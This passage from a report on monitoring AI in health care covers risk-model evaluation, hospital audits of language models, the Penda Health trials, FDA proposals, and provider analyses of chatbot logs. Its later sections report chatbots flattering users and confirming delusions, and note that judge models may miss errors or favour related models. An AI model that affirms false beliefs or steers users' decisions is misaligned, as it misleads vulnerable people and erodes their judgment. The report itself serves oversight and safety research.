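One of these, a regression discontinuity design, compares patients just above the alert threshold with patients just below it. A patient with a score of 31% is much like one with 29%, so if only the first triggers an alert, a jump in outcomes at the threshold shows the effect of the alert. The method normally requires a fixed model and threshold, but Odeh-Couvertier, Zayas-Cabán and colleagues (2025), in *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction*, extend it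 to models and thresholds that change. They calculate the score each patient would have received under earlier versions, then compare patients with similar scores across all versions.

In one simulation, a clinic referred patients to a heart disease prevention program and kept adjusting the threshold to hold referrals at 30%. The method estimated that referral raised attendance by 24.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 19.3 to 28.8), and the true figure was 24.7. But the design needs staff to follow the threshold strictly. It also estimates the benefit only for patients near the threshold, and the sickest patients are usually far above it.

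### Correcting for treatment with statistics

A hospital can also leave care alone and adjust the numbers. Ansari and colleagues derive a correction for precision:

true precision = observed precision − (alert's effect on the overall event rate) / (share of patients flagged)

In the example, the alert lowered the overall rate of deterioration from 5% to 3%, an effect of −2 percentage points, and flagged 10% of patients. The formula gives 20% + 2%/10% = 40%, which is correct.

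Once doctors are acting on alerts, nobody can observe the 5%, so the hospital has to estimate the effect from how many extra patients get treatment and how much the treatment helps them. Here an extra 10% of patients got treatment that lowered their risk by 20 points, which lowered the overall risk by 2 points. If the hospital believed that the treatment lowered risk by only 10 points, it would calculate a precision of 30%. Overestimating the benefit is more dangerous. If the model's true precision has fallen to 20% and the treatment does nothing, a hospital that assumes a 20-point benefit will calculate 40% and see no problem.

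The method also assumes one prediction per patient or hospital stay, so it doesn't fit a sepsis score that updates all day.

Another approach is to monitor only the patients who got standard care, since no extra treatment altered their outcomes. However, they aren't typical patients, because doctors tend to treat the sickest. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, show that this approach can still work if the hospital compares patients with the same predicted risk, and if the choice to treat them is either unrelated to how they would have fared untreated or biased by a constant amount. Suppose 25% of untreated patients with a 30% predicted risk used to deteriorate, because doctors spotted and treated the worst cases. If that figure rises to 35% and doctors' habits haven't changed, the 10-point rise is real, even though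 neither figure is right for patients in general.

A doctor who suspects that the model is failing may start relying on other signs. In the researchers' simulations, the chance of detecting a decline dropped by 30% when doctors made this shift at the same time as the model declined. Heavy trust in the model also delayed detection. When the simulated doctors treated nearly everyone above a 50% risk, almost no untreated high-risk patients remained, and a decline concentrated in that group took much longer to detect.

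Weighting, as in Pinterest's sampling, can partly make up for such gaps. But if only one high-risk patient in a thousand goes untreated, a single patient's outcome can greatly change the result. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) compared such methods in simulations of a model that predicts readmission to hospital. The unadjusted method was sometimes the fastest to raise an alarm and sometimes among the slowest. Randomizing treatment sped up detection only when the model's performance declined for patients on the less common treatment option. The most sensitive method checked whether predictions were too extreme in any subgroup, and it did about as well without randomization.

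That result weakens the statistical case for withholding alerts, at least when hospitals record everything that drives doctors' decisions, which they can't verify from the data. *Prediction Under Interventions*, which applies a related weighting method to liver transplants, also found bias in simulations where the assumptions failed. All of these corrections need a record of who saw the alert and what they did next, which a hospital has to start keeping at launch.

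### Trials that measure what happens to patients

All these methods except the threshold comparison mainly try to recover the model's accuracy. A hospital also needs to know whether patients are better off, which Stanford tracks separately as impact. Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026) write in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* that tracking death rates after launch gives some warning, but the warning comes late and can't show that the model was responsible.

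A randomized trial can test whether the warnings help, but the number of patients it needs depends heavily on whom it randomizes. In the example, a trial that randomizes only flagged patients would need about 80 in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the fall from 40% to 20%. A trial that randomizes all patients would need about 1,500 in each group, because it has to detect a smaller fall, from 5% to 3%. Detecting a drop in deaths from 10% to 9% would take about 13,500 in each group.

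Hospitals often can't randomize individual patients, because a nurse who sees alerts for one patient may treat the next one differently. They can instead randomize whole wards, which requires still more patients, or switch the alert on ward by ward in random order. This staggered rollout is easier to accept because every ward eventually gets the alert. But the comparison ends when the last ward joins, so it can't detect a later decline. Anything else that changes during the rollout can also make the result harder to interpret, as Poland's change in screening policy did for the colonoscopy study.

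Trials are slow as well. Fosset and colleagues point out that the international definition of sepsis changed in 2016, which would have redefined the outcome of a trial halfway through. By the time a trial's results are out, the hospital may be using another version of the model. One sensible compromise is to run a full trial at launch and a smaller one after a major update, and to use the cheaper methods in between.

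Few products get even the first trial. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, examined every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorized by December 5, 2025. They linked 34 of the 1,357 devices (2.5%) to trials registered in advance, though they classed four of those trials as retrospective. Only 12 devices had posted results. The main endpoint was diagnostic accuracy or another stand-in for health in 28 of the 34 trials, and a process measure such as workflow efficiency in three. The other three trials, covering 0.2% of all devices, had a main endpoint that matters directly to patients, such as death, serious illness, readmission, quality of life or the ability to function.

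Accuracy is a more reasonable endpoint for the radiology products that make up most of the list than for a sepsis alert, because treating a brain bleed doesn't change whether it was on the scan. But finding more bleeds helps patients only if someone treats them in time.

The count is probably too low. Abulibdeh and colleagues took trial numbers from the summaries published when the agency authorizes a device, so they could easily have missed trials that began after release. They also couldn't open some of the summaries. They searched PubMed for studies of patient outcomes, but didn't search systematically for unregistered trials. Still, even if they missed nine out of every ten trials with such endpoints, only about 2% of the devices would have one.

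## Monitoring language models used by clinicians and patients

A hospital that uses a language model has to decide what counts as an error before it can measure how often errors occur, because free text has no single correct answer. Two quite different summaries of the same visit can both be good. A sepsis prediction is simpler to check because the patient either develops sepsis or doesn't, even if treatment makes the result harder to interpret.

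The same language model may draft discharge summaries, answer questions about a patient's record and translate instructions, and its supplier can change it without telling the hospital. In *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual account of drift fits such models badly. A sepsis model is trained on a particular group of patients, so it gets worse as patients change. A general language model was not trained for one clinical task on one population, so there is less reason to expect a steady decline. Kellogg, Ye and colleagues expect its performance to vary with the prompt, the setting and the age of its medical knowledge. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* points out that clinicians and patients also change what they ask for once they have some experience with a tool.

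### What to compare the text with

Each kind of tool needs its own standard of comparison, and each has a failure that is easy to overlook.

| Tool | Compare its output with | Failure that is easy to overlook |
|---|---|---|
| Note-writing tool (AI scribe) | The recording of the visit | A fluent note that leaves something out |
| Record assistant, such as Stanford's ChatEHR | The patient's full record | An old but important result missing from the answer |
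| Decision support, which comments on a diagnosis or treatment plan | Independent clinicians' judgment of the case | No warning when there should have been one |
| Patient-facing chatbot | Clinicians' reading of the whole conversation, and what the patient did next | A sick person who feels reassured and stays home |

Patient-facing chatbots are the hardest to check. Reviewers have to count both missed warning signs and false alarms. The provider's logs also end before the patient decides what to do, and the trial by Bean and colleagues showed how much can go wrong at that point. A clinic can phone a sample of patients to ask what they did, but nobody is in a position to do this for people who take mental-health problems to a general-purpose chatbot.

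A hospital can catch changes by the supplier by rerunning a fixed set of cases. Stanford does this whenever a supplier announces an update, but Kellogg and colleagues warn that hospitals may not always know when the model has changed, so it is safer to rerun the cases on a schedule too. Each case needs several runs because the answers vary. If a tool normally passes 90% of 200 cases, randomness in the answers could move a single run by about 2 percentage points, which would make a real fall of 3 points hard to see. Averaging five runs would cut that random movement to less than 1 point. A fixed set doesn't cover new kinds of request, so the hospital also needs a sample from live use.

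### Monitoring by capability or by task

Hospitals have usually monitored one tool at a time. Kellogg and colleagues propose grouping tools by the ability they share, such as summarizing, translating or extracting facts, and monitoring each ability across all the tools that use the same model. They call this capability-based monitoring.

In one hypothetical example, a hospital uses the same model to summarize hospital stays, write visit notes and draft discharge instructions. Staff report missing information in all three, but too rarely to reveal a pattern. When the hospital pools the reports, it finds that the errors occur when the input is very long. It can then shorten the input for all three tools at once.

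Pooling counts across tools can make a shared fault easier to detect. Suppose three tools each produce 1,000 documents a month, of which 10 normally have something missing, and a fault raises that to 15 for each tool. Chance alone would produce a count of 15 or more in about one month in 12, so no single tool's count would look alarming. The pooled count would rise from 30 to 45, and chance would produce a count that high in less than one month in 100.

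But pooling can also hide a fault. If only the discharge instructions get worse, going from 10 errors a month to 20, the pooled count rises to 40, a level that occurs by chance about one month in 20. For that tool alone, a count of 20 would occur by chance less than once in 200 months. Errors are also more likely to cause harm in some tasks than in others. A nurse may notice a gap in a draft summary, but a patient at home probably won't notice that the instructions omit a drug.

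Kellogg and colleagues consider ongoing monitoring of every task impractical, though they accept that very high-risk uses will probably still need it. They have not tested their proposal, and their example is hypothetical. The proposal also requires a hospital to know which model each product runs on. A hospital that knows this can label each error by both tool and ability, then count errors each way, with little extra work.

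One proposal is to have judge models screen outputs often and people review the flagged cases, to keep the workload manageable. Reviewers should also read some unflagged outputs to catch what the judge missed. The monitoring plan also needs a person responsible for finding the cause of any decline in performance, and a way to find unreported prompts that staff have written for their own use.

### Benchmarks, automatic graders and experts

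*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, by a mostly Google team, starts from "critical user journeys". Each describes a user, a goal and the steps between them, such as a clinician drafting a discharge summary. Teams then use three methods to evaluate accuracy, safety and usefulness:

- **Closed-question benchmarks**, such as medical licensing exams, are cheap to rerun and can show that a model has lost basic knowledge. They look little like real use, and the model may have seen the questions in training.
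- **Automatic graders** are judge models that score free text against a written rubric. The team prefers a judge from a different model family than the system it grades.
- **Expert reviewers** are slow and expensive, but the other two methods depend on them for a standard of what a good answer is.

Accuracy, safety and usefulness need separate scores. An accurate answer can be unsafe if it gives details that help someone harm themselves, and an accurate and safe answer is useless to a patient who can't understand it. The team cites a review of more than 760 evaluations of language models in health care, which found that they focused too much on accuracy and too little on safety and usefulness in practice.

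The team thinks complaints and reports of serious harm probably won't be enough after release, and wants developers and hospitals to look for failures actively. Combining the methods makes sense because they fail in different ways. But the framework leaves each team that uses it to set its own pass marks, and it offers no evidence that hospitals using it catch more harm. A team could also run all three methods without looking at a single real conversation, but they work as monitoring only if the cases come from current use.

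### Auditing a note-writing tool

An audit of an AI scribe starts with a random sample of visits. The hospital can add visits where errors seem more likely, such as those with an interpreter or a long list of drugs, as long as it weights them correctly in the totals. It has to arrange the audit before the visits take place, because patients must give permission and the vendor must keep the recordings long enough.

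Reviewers then compare each note with the recording. To find inventions, they check that the recording supports every statement in the note. To find omissions, they listen for every medically important fact and check that it is in the note. Finding omissions takes longer, and reviewers can't do it by reading only the note. They should use the audio instead of the tool's transcript, because if the software misheard a drug's name, the transcript and the note will contain the same mistake.

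Severity should depend on what could happen if the next clinician believed the note.

| | Minor | Serious |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The note leaves out that a cough is worse at night | The note leaves out an allergy to penicillin |
| Invention | The note records good sleep, which nobody discussed | The note records a normal heart examination that never took place |

A wrong dose is partly an omission and partly an invention, so the team has to agree beforehand on how to count it. Two clinicians should grade each error independently, because the error rate is unreliable if they often disagree. They should grade both the tool's draft, to measure the software's errors, and the note the doctor signed, to measure the errors patients are exposed to. If the error rate in drafts stays the same but more errors remain in the signed notes, doctors are checking less carefully.

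Even if an audit of 200 notes finds no serious errors, up to 1.5% of all notes could still contain them. To cover more notes, the hospital can use a judge model, but it first has to check the judge against clinicians who haven't seen its verdicts. Suppose clinicians find a serious omission in 30 of 300 notes. The judge flags 24 of those 30, along with 27 of the 270 good notes. Its flags would put the omission rate at 17%, when the clinicians found 10%. The prevalence correction can remove that bias, but the judge's catch rate is estimated from only 30 notes, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 61% to 92%. The team needs separate figures for omissions and inventions, and new ones whenever the judge changes.

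Using several language models as judges may help. *FDA Awards Cognita Imaging $1.29M to Validate LLM-as-a-Jury Evaluation* (Pennic, 2026) describes an 18-month project funded by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A panel of language models will grade radiology reports written by people and by AI for about a million examinations, far more than the few hundred in a typical study with human readers. Radiologists will review cases with large discrepancies. But models can agree on a wrong answer, as they sometimes did in Fang and colleagues' study of brain scans, so radiologists should also read some reports on which the whole panel agrees.

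### AI Consult at Penda Health

The most detailed evidence on a language model in live care comes from Penda Health, a network of 16 primary care clinics in Kenya. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of AI Consult, a language model tool that reads the record during a visit and warns the clinician about possible mistakes.

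In the first version, released in February 2024, clinicians had to click a button to ask for advice. Penda's quality team scored the answers in 100 randomly chosen cases from 1 (actively harmful) to 5 (outstanding). Of these, 64 scored 5, 21 scored 4, 14 scored 3, and one had too little documentation to score. The advice looked safe, but clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits and often ignored advice that was correct.

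Penda rebuilt the tool to run in the background. Green means no concern, yellow is an optional warning, and red is a pop-up that the clinician has to acknowledge before continuing. The team then changed several things in response to what happened when clinicians used it:

- **Timing:** At first, the team considered running the check when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to change. The tool now runs when the clinician leaves an important field in the record.
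- **Repeated alerts:** Acknowledging one red alert could trigger another check on an unfinished section, which produced a string of pointless pop-ups. Engineers stopped acknowledgments from triggering checks.
- **Thresholds:** Red alerts appeared too often for gaps in the patient's history. Penda relaxed that rule but kept red alerts for missing vital signs.

A test of the model alone would have missed the first two problems. Penda set the thresholds mainly through instructions and examples in the prompt. This design makes it easy to switch models, but a new model might respond differently to the same prompt, so Penda would have to recheck the alert rates after each switch.

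The study compared 39,849 visits in 15 clinics, where about half the clinicians had access to the tool. Independent physicians rated visits from the records, without knowing the patients' identities. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or about one fewer diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error in every 14. The effect grew after Penda began encouraging clinicians to use the tool. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

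Penda and OpenAI, whose GPT-4o model powered the tool, ran the study themselves. The ratings were based on written records, so better record-keeping could account for some of the improvement. The share of visits that initially triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group, but clinicians may have learned either to give better care or just what to write to avoid the alert.

The study also shows that a hospital's estimate of benefit can depend heavily on who or what rates the visits. GPT-4.1's ratings showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 13% in the physicians' ratings. Inconsistent ratings by the physicians could have hidden part of a real effect. But GPT-4.1 comes from the same company as GPT-4o, and it may have favored records that followed GPT-4o's advice.

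### The later trial in the same clinics

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then tested whether patients did better with AI Consult. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without it and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Experts judged that treatment had failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

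Michigan Public (2026) describes this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, although the unadjusted rate was slightly higher with AI. The adjustment matters because the groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic had 24 control patients and 329 AI patients, and another had 585 control patients and 90 AI patients. Adjusting for this is reasonable, but a result that changes direction when adjusted is weak evidence of a benefit.

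The experts preferred the AI group's records, which had 1.74 times the odds of containing an appropriate diagnosis. As in the earlier pattern, records were better but health did not clearly improve. The benefit may be real but too small to detect when so few treatments fail. Michigan Public reports that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect it. A clinic could not use monthly treatment failures to measure whether such a tool works, so it has to rely on expert review of the care itself.

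In the trial, experts reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts. They rated 91.8% as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 3.1% as somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, and 1.1% as plainly so. Penda's earlier audit had found no harmful advice in 99 scored cases, but finding none in a sample of that size doesn't rule out a rate of 3%. The trial's review covered only red alerts, so it can't show how often the tool gave a green light to a mistake.

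The review also found that much of the good advice had limited effect. Clinicians followed it fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%, and the experts considered their response unjustified in 71.6%. Penda might gain more from finding out why clinicians did not fully follow the advice than from a more accurate model.

### The FDA's question about uncertainty before release

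On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. On its page for the paper, the agency stresses that the document is neither guidance nor a proposed policy change, and leaves open whether the ideas would need new legal powers.

The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI medical devices sorts uses by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) summarizes the paper's three ideas for monitoring: manufacturers could periodically repeat their benchmark tests against thresholds set in advance, have clinicians review samples of real inputs and outputs, and watch for declines caused by changes in patients, data or the underlying model. The agency also asks whether software agents could do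 some of the supervision. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the paper would hold a judge model to the same standard of independence as a human expert.

Updates are hard to manage when a manufacturer builds its device on another company's model. The paper raises the possibility of a predetermined change control plan, in which the FDA approves certain kinds of change in advance. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that the agency wants to know how manufacturers could detect changes to the underlying model, for example through contracts or technical controls.

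The most disputed question is whether the FDA should "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks in return for closer monitoring after release. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices through FDA review, strongly favors this. It argues that a study before release tests one version of a product in one group of patients, while monitoring follows the product as it changes. Companies would also pay for more of the evidence after they started earning money.

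The argument is right about what monitoring can add, but patients would bear the extra uncertainty while the evidence came in. It also depends on the monitoring taking place, and few of the tools in the review cited by Dolin and colleagues had a plan for it. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) notes that earlier FDA guidance already allowed data collected after release to fill some gaps, but that the agency has been reluctant to allow this in practice. Lenz also thinks the monitoring ideas may require new powers. If the FDA could not enforce monitoring, it would be accepting less evidence before release with no guarantee of getting the rest later.

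Some of the companies that would gain from lighter review have resisted the monitoring that would come in exchange. MedTech Dive reports that AdvaMed, a trade group for device makers, opposed "duplicative or prescriptive new requirements" for monitoring in answering an earlier FDA request about AI devices. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce accepts monitoring in proportion to risk but objects to treating software as riskier just because patients use it directly.

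Health care providers have a different worry: who will be responsible. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that provider groups want manufacturers to answer for safety and performance because manufacturers are best equipped to evaluate the tools. That is fair for the model itself, but a manufacturer can't see whether a doctor corrected a note or a patient went to the hospital, so it would still need the providers' data.

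The trade is easiest to defend for a tool whose errors are frequent enough to measure, do limited harm, and reach a clinician who can correct them. It is much harder to defend for a chatbot that advises people with chest pain whether to seek emergency care, because its worst failures could be rare and fatal, and the company might never hear about them.

New rules may leave out some tools that hospitals already use. Innolitics thinks AI scribes may not count as medical devices under the paper, and Covington notes that the FDA hasn't settled which functions count. Covington also expects that formal policy could take months or years. For now, a hospital that wants to know its scribe's error rate will have to measure it or require the vendor to do so in the contract.

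## Learning from how people use general-purpose chatbots

A hospital can check its scribe's notes against recordings because the number of visits is manageable and the patients have agreed. A public chatbot has far more conversations to check, and its users haven't agreed to such a review. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports about 2.6 billion consumer messages a day in June 2025, and someone who asks about a rash or a divorce doesn't expect an employee to read the conversation. Providers therefore use language models to read the conversations and pass on only totals and general descriptions.

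### How Clio sorts conversations that nobody reads

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, built a tool called Clio for this purpose and has since renamed it Anthropic Insights. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. A model reads each conversation and answers a set question about it, such as what the user wanted done. Its instructions tell it to leave out private details.
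2. Another model converts each answer into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and a standard algorithm groups answers whose numbers are close together. Each group is a cluster.
3. Clio drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. A model reads a sample of the answers in each remaining cluster and writes a title and a short description, again without private details.
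5. A model checks the descriptions and removes any cluster that still reveals something private.

Clio then arranges the clusters, often thousands of them, into a hierarchy that an analyst can browse. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

The main advantage is that nobody has to decide beforehand what to look for. In one case, Clio grouped many accounts that were asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but the accounts belonged to a coordinated spam operation, and Anthropic removed them. Clio also revealed errors in Anthropic's safety filters, which wrongly flagged résumés and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters, and often missed translations of sexually explicit text. Anthropic identified these errors by comparing the filters' results with another Claude model's ratings, so a mistake that both systems made would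 not have shown up.

In safety work of this sort, unlike in research, Anthropic does not remove small clusters or run the final privacy check, can trace results to individual accounts, and lets a few authorized staff read flagged conversations. Users may not realize this if they have read only Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, which says that employees get no access to raw conversations.

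### OpenAI's fixed labels

Chatterji and colleagues chose their categories in advance. They sampled about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and picked one message from each. The researchers saw only the labels that a model gave these messages. One model first removed personal details. Another then read each message, along with up to ten earlier ones for context, labeled it as work or not work, and assigned it one of 24 topics and one of 332 work activities.

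Fixed labels let analysts compare one month with the next. Clio's clusters are much less suitable for this, and Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that two runs on the same data will produce different clusters. It recommends fixed categories for measuring how common something is, and clusters for understanding what each category contains. With a fixed list, however, a harm nobody anticipated will end up under "Other".

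Both teams tested their methods, but the tests were limited. Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics, and Clio put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. They also ran Clio on 5,000 real conversations and found no private information in the final clusters. However, the accuracy test covered only topics, and Anthropic acknowledges that the original work didn't validate Clio on questions about how the model behaved or how the user felt, which matter most for finding harm.

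Chatterji and colleagues compared the model's labels with human judgments on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations that users had agreed to share, and report that the two correlated highly. In a critical blog post, *How People Use ChatGPT*, Thoughtful Technologist points out that this check used only 149 conversations and that the human labelers often disagreed with one another. If a classifier matched people on 80% of 149 conversations, its true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 73% to 86%.

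WildChat may also be a poor dataset for testing. When Anthropic let outside researchers try their questions on WildChat in 2026, some that worked well produced misleading categories on real Claude conversations, because WildChat contains more casual and creative use. OpenAI's labels could have the same problem.

### What people use chatbots for

By June 2025, 73% of ChatGPT messages were unrelated to work, up from 53% a year earlier. Practical guidance, finding information and writing made up about 77% of conversations. Only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4% were games or role-play.

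That contradicts an earlier ranking, based on posts on sites such as Reddit, that put therapy and companionship first among uses of generative AI. The logs are better evidence on this point, since people are more likely to post about a chatbot that comforted them than about one that fixed their grammar. But 1.9% of 2.6 billion daily messages is about 50 million a day. A provider that allocated its monitoring by share of use would devote very little of it to the conversations where a bad answer could do the most damage.

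Providers also have different users. Programming made up 4.2% of ChatGPT messages but about a third of work-related Claude conversations. Part of the gap comes from how the two studies chose their samples, and Chatterji and colleagues attribute part of it to differences between their users. A rate of harm measured on one chatbot may therefore be a poor estimate for another.

### Signs of psychosis, suicidal planning and emotional reliance

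OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave the figures below after an update to GPT-5. The shares of users and messages come from what OpenAI called an "initial analysis", and the falls in live use are also estimates. A bad response is one that didn't fully comply with OpenAI's guidelines. The last column shows how clinicians rated the updated GPT-5 against the older GPT-4o on difficult conversations.

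| Sign in the conversation | Users active in a given week | Messages | Fall in bad responses in live use | Fall according to clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65% | 39% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 65% | 52% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | About 80% | 42% |

The message figure for suicide is broader than the user figure because it includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converts the first two rows to 560,000 and 1.2 million people a week, based on ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users. Adding the rows would count some people twice.

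These figures don't show that ChatGPT made anybody ill, because many of these people would have had the same symptoms without it and OpenAI had no comparison group. The counts are also uncertain, because false alarms can make up a large share of the flags when an event is rare. OpenAI says it accepts some false positives to catch more real cases, but the announcement doesn't give the detector's error rates, so readers can't correct the estimates.

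OpenAI worked with more than 170 clinicians, wrote detailed guides to good and bad responses, and retrained GPT-5. It reports the falls in bad responses in live use relative to the August 2025 version, but doesn't give that version's rates. A 65% fall could be from 10% bad responses to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%.

The clinicians' ratings showed smaller improvements than the other measures, though the clinicians compared GPT-5 with a different model than those measures did. Their ratings are still the most convincing evidence. OpenAI used its guides both to train the model and to grade it, so the automatic scores partly measure how well the model learned OpenAI's rules. On one set of hard mental-health conversations, the automatic compliance score rose from 27% to 92%. The clinicians judged the responses for themselves, although they agreed with each other only 71 to 77% of the time. Nobody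 followed up the users, so it is unknown whether better responses led more of them to call a helpline or see a doctor.

### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

OpenAI's categories mostly describe the user's state of mind. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, asked instead what a conversation might do to the user's judgment. They used Clio on 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from about a week in December 2025, and had a model rate each relevant one from "none" to "severe" for three risks:

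- Reality distortion, where the conversation could leave the user with false beliefs. A severe case is a model that confirms a delusion about a government plot.
- Value judgment distortion, where the user hands moral judgments to the model, for instance by asking it repeatedly whether a partner is a bad person.
- Action distortion, where the user lets the model make decisions that depend on personal values, such as what to write to an ex.

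All three measure the potential for harm. Someone who has Claude write a breakup message may be happy with it, and a transcript rarely shows what the person really values.

Severe reality distortion was the most common of the three severe ratings, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two were rarer, but each occurred in more than one in 10,000 conversations. About one conversation in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user, such as someone in an acute crisis.

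The rates differed widely by topic. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe rating on at least one of the three risks, as did about 5% of those about health and wellness. The rate was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of use. If more programmers signed up, the overall rate would fall without any improvement in conversations about relationships.

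Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. In 0.018%, users regretted something they had done with the model's help. Some had sent a message Claude drafted, then came back to write "it wasn't me." The researchers think these rates are probably too low, since most people who regret a message won't return to the same conversation to report it.

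The ratings are less certain than the decimal places make them appear. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels. A classifier that always output "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". The 95% figure therefore gives little assurance about the severe cases, where even a tiny false-positive rate could account for much of the count. Sharma and colleagues say readers should not treat their results as high-precision estimates.

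The descriptions need even more caution than the rates. Clio's instructions tell the model to prefer clusters that clearly describe harmful behavior, and Anthropic warns that the labels can make minor problems sound serious, for example by calling ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice". These descriptions are the source of the finding that flattery and agreement were the most common route to reality distortion. The finding is plausible, especially after OpenAI's tests missed the same fault in GPT-4o, but the study can't establish precisely how common it was.

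To see whether things were getting worse, the researchers needed older conversations, most of which Anthropic keeps for only a limited time. They therefore used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, which Anthropic keeps for longer. Between late 2024 and late 2025, conversations judged moderate or severe became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025, soon after the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The rise also appeared within the riskiest topics, so a shift in topics can't fully explain it. A change in who leaves ratings might explain it, because as models make fewer basic mistakes, fewer people click thumbs down over broken code, and personal conversations become a larger share of those rated. People may also have become more willing to confide in Claude.

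Users gave a thumbs up to the moderate and severe conversations more often than to the average conversation. This was true even where they seemed to have adopted a false belief, though not where they had expressed regret. A provider that measured quality by user approval would therefore count some of the most worrying conversations as successes. The researchers also tested a preference model, which scores responses during training. Choosing the responses it scored highest did not much change the share of disempowering answers to 360 artificial prompts designed to invite them.

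Whether this is harmful depends on how people would feel about it later. Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring to someone else isn't bad in itself, and that the approval ratings could reflect a lasting wish to defer. Asking the same users again after a few months would test this better than further analysis of the transcripts.

### Reports on banned accounts

Providers also publish reports on deliberate misuse, including covert influence campaigns, which try to sway public opinion or politics while hiding who is behind them. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) announced a ban on a group of ChatGPT accounts that originated in Russia. The operators used them to promote the "International Burke Institute", a self-described expert community based in Israel.

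Logs are unusually good evidence of how such groups work, because operators also use chatbots for their paperwork. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a network that asked ChatGPT to polish its internal work reports and to write code for logging in to several social media platforms. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. The user also asked for edits to status reports, and from these OpenAI inferred a "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained" effort to suppress dissent, which a review of the refused request alone would have missed.

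The number of accounts a provider bans is much less informative. A hundred bans could cover nearly all of the abusive accounts or only 1% of them, and the count can rise while misuse falls if detection improves. One operator may also run dozens of accounts and open more after a ban, so the count doesn't show how many people are involved. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probable Russian operation that returned after OpenAI acted against it, and that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models.

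A count of bans also doesn't show whether anyone believed the propaganda. Investigators would have to look at news outlets and social networks to find that out. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that operators typically combine AI with ordinary websites and fake accounts, so the count doesn't show how much the AI contributed either. These reports would be more useful if they also included how long each operation ran before the ban and how many cases outsiders had found first.

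### Who is missing from the logs

Published usage rates leave out many people, often for good reasons. Chatterji and colleagues excluded users who said they were under 18, had opted out of sharing their messages for training, or weren't logged in. They also excluded deleted conversations and banned accounts. Their results give a reasonable picture of ordinary adult use, but don't cover teenagers or the people OpenAI had caught breaking its rules.

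The data also leave out many business customers. OpenAI's study excluded its business, enterprise and education plans, and Anthropic's research runs exclude companies that build their own products on Claude. If one of those products were a companion app for lonely people, its users wouldn't appear in any of the rates above. Anthropic includes some of this traffic in safety investigations, but not traffic from certain customers whose contracts prevent it from keeping their data.

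When people run an open-weight model on their own computers, no provider has a log of what they do. This can make bans look more effective than they are, because if a banned user switches to a downloaded model, the provider records less misuse even though the person continues it.

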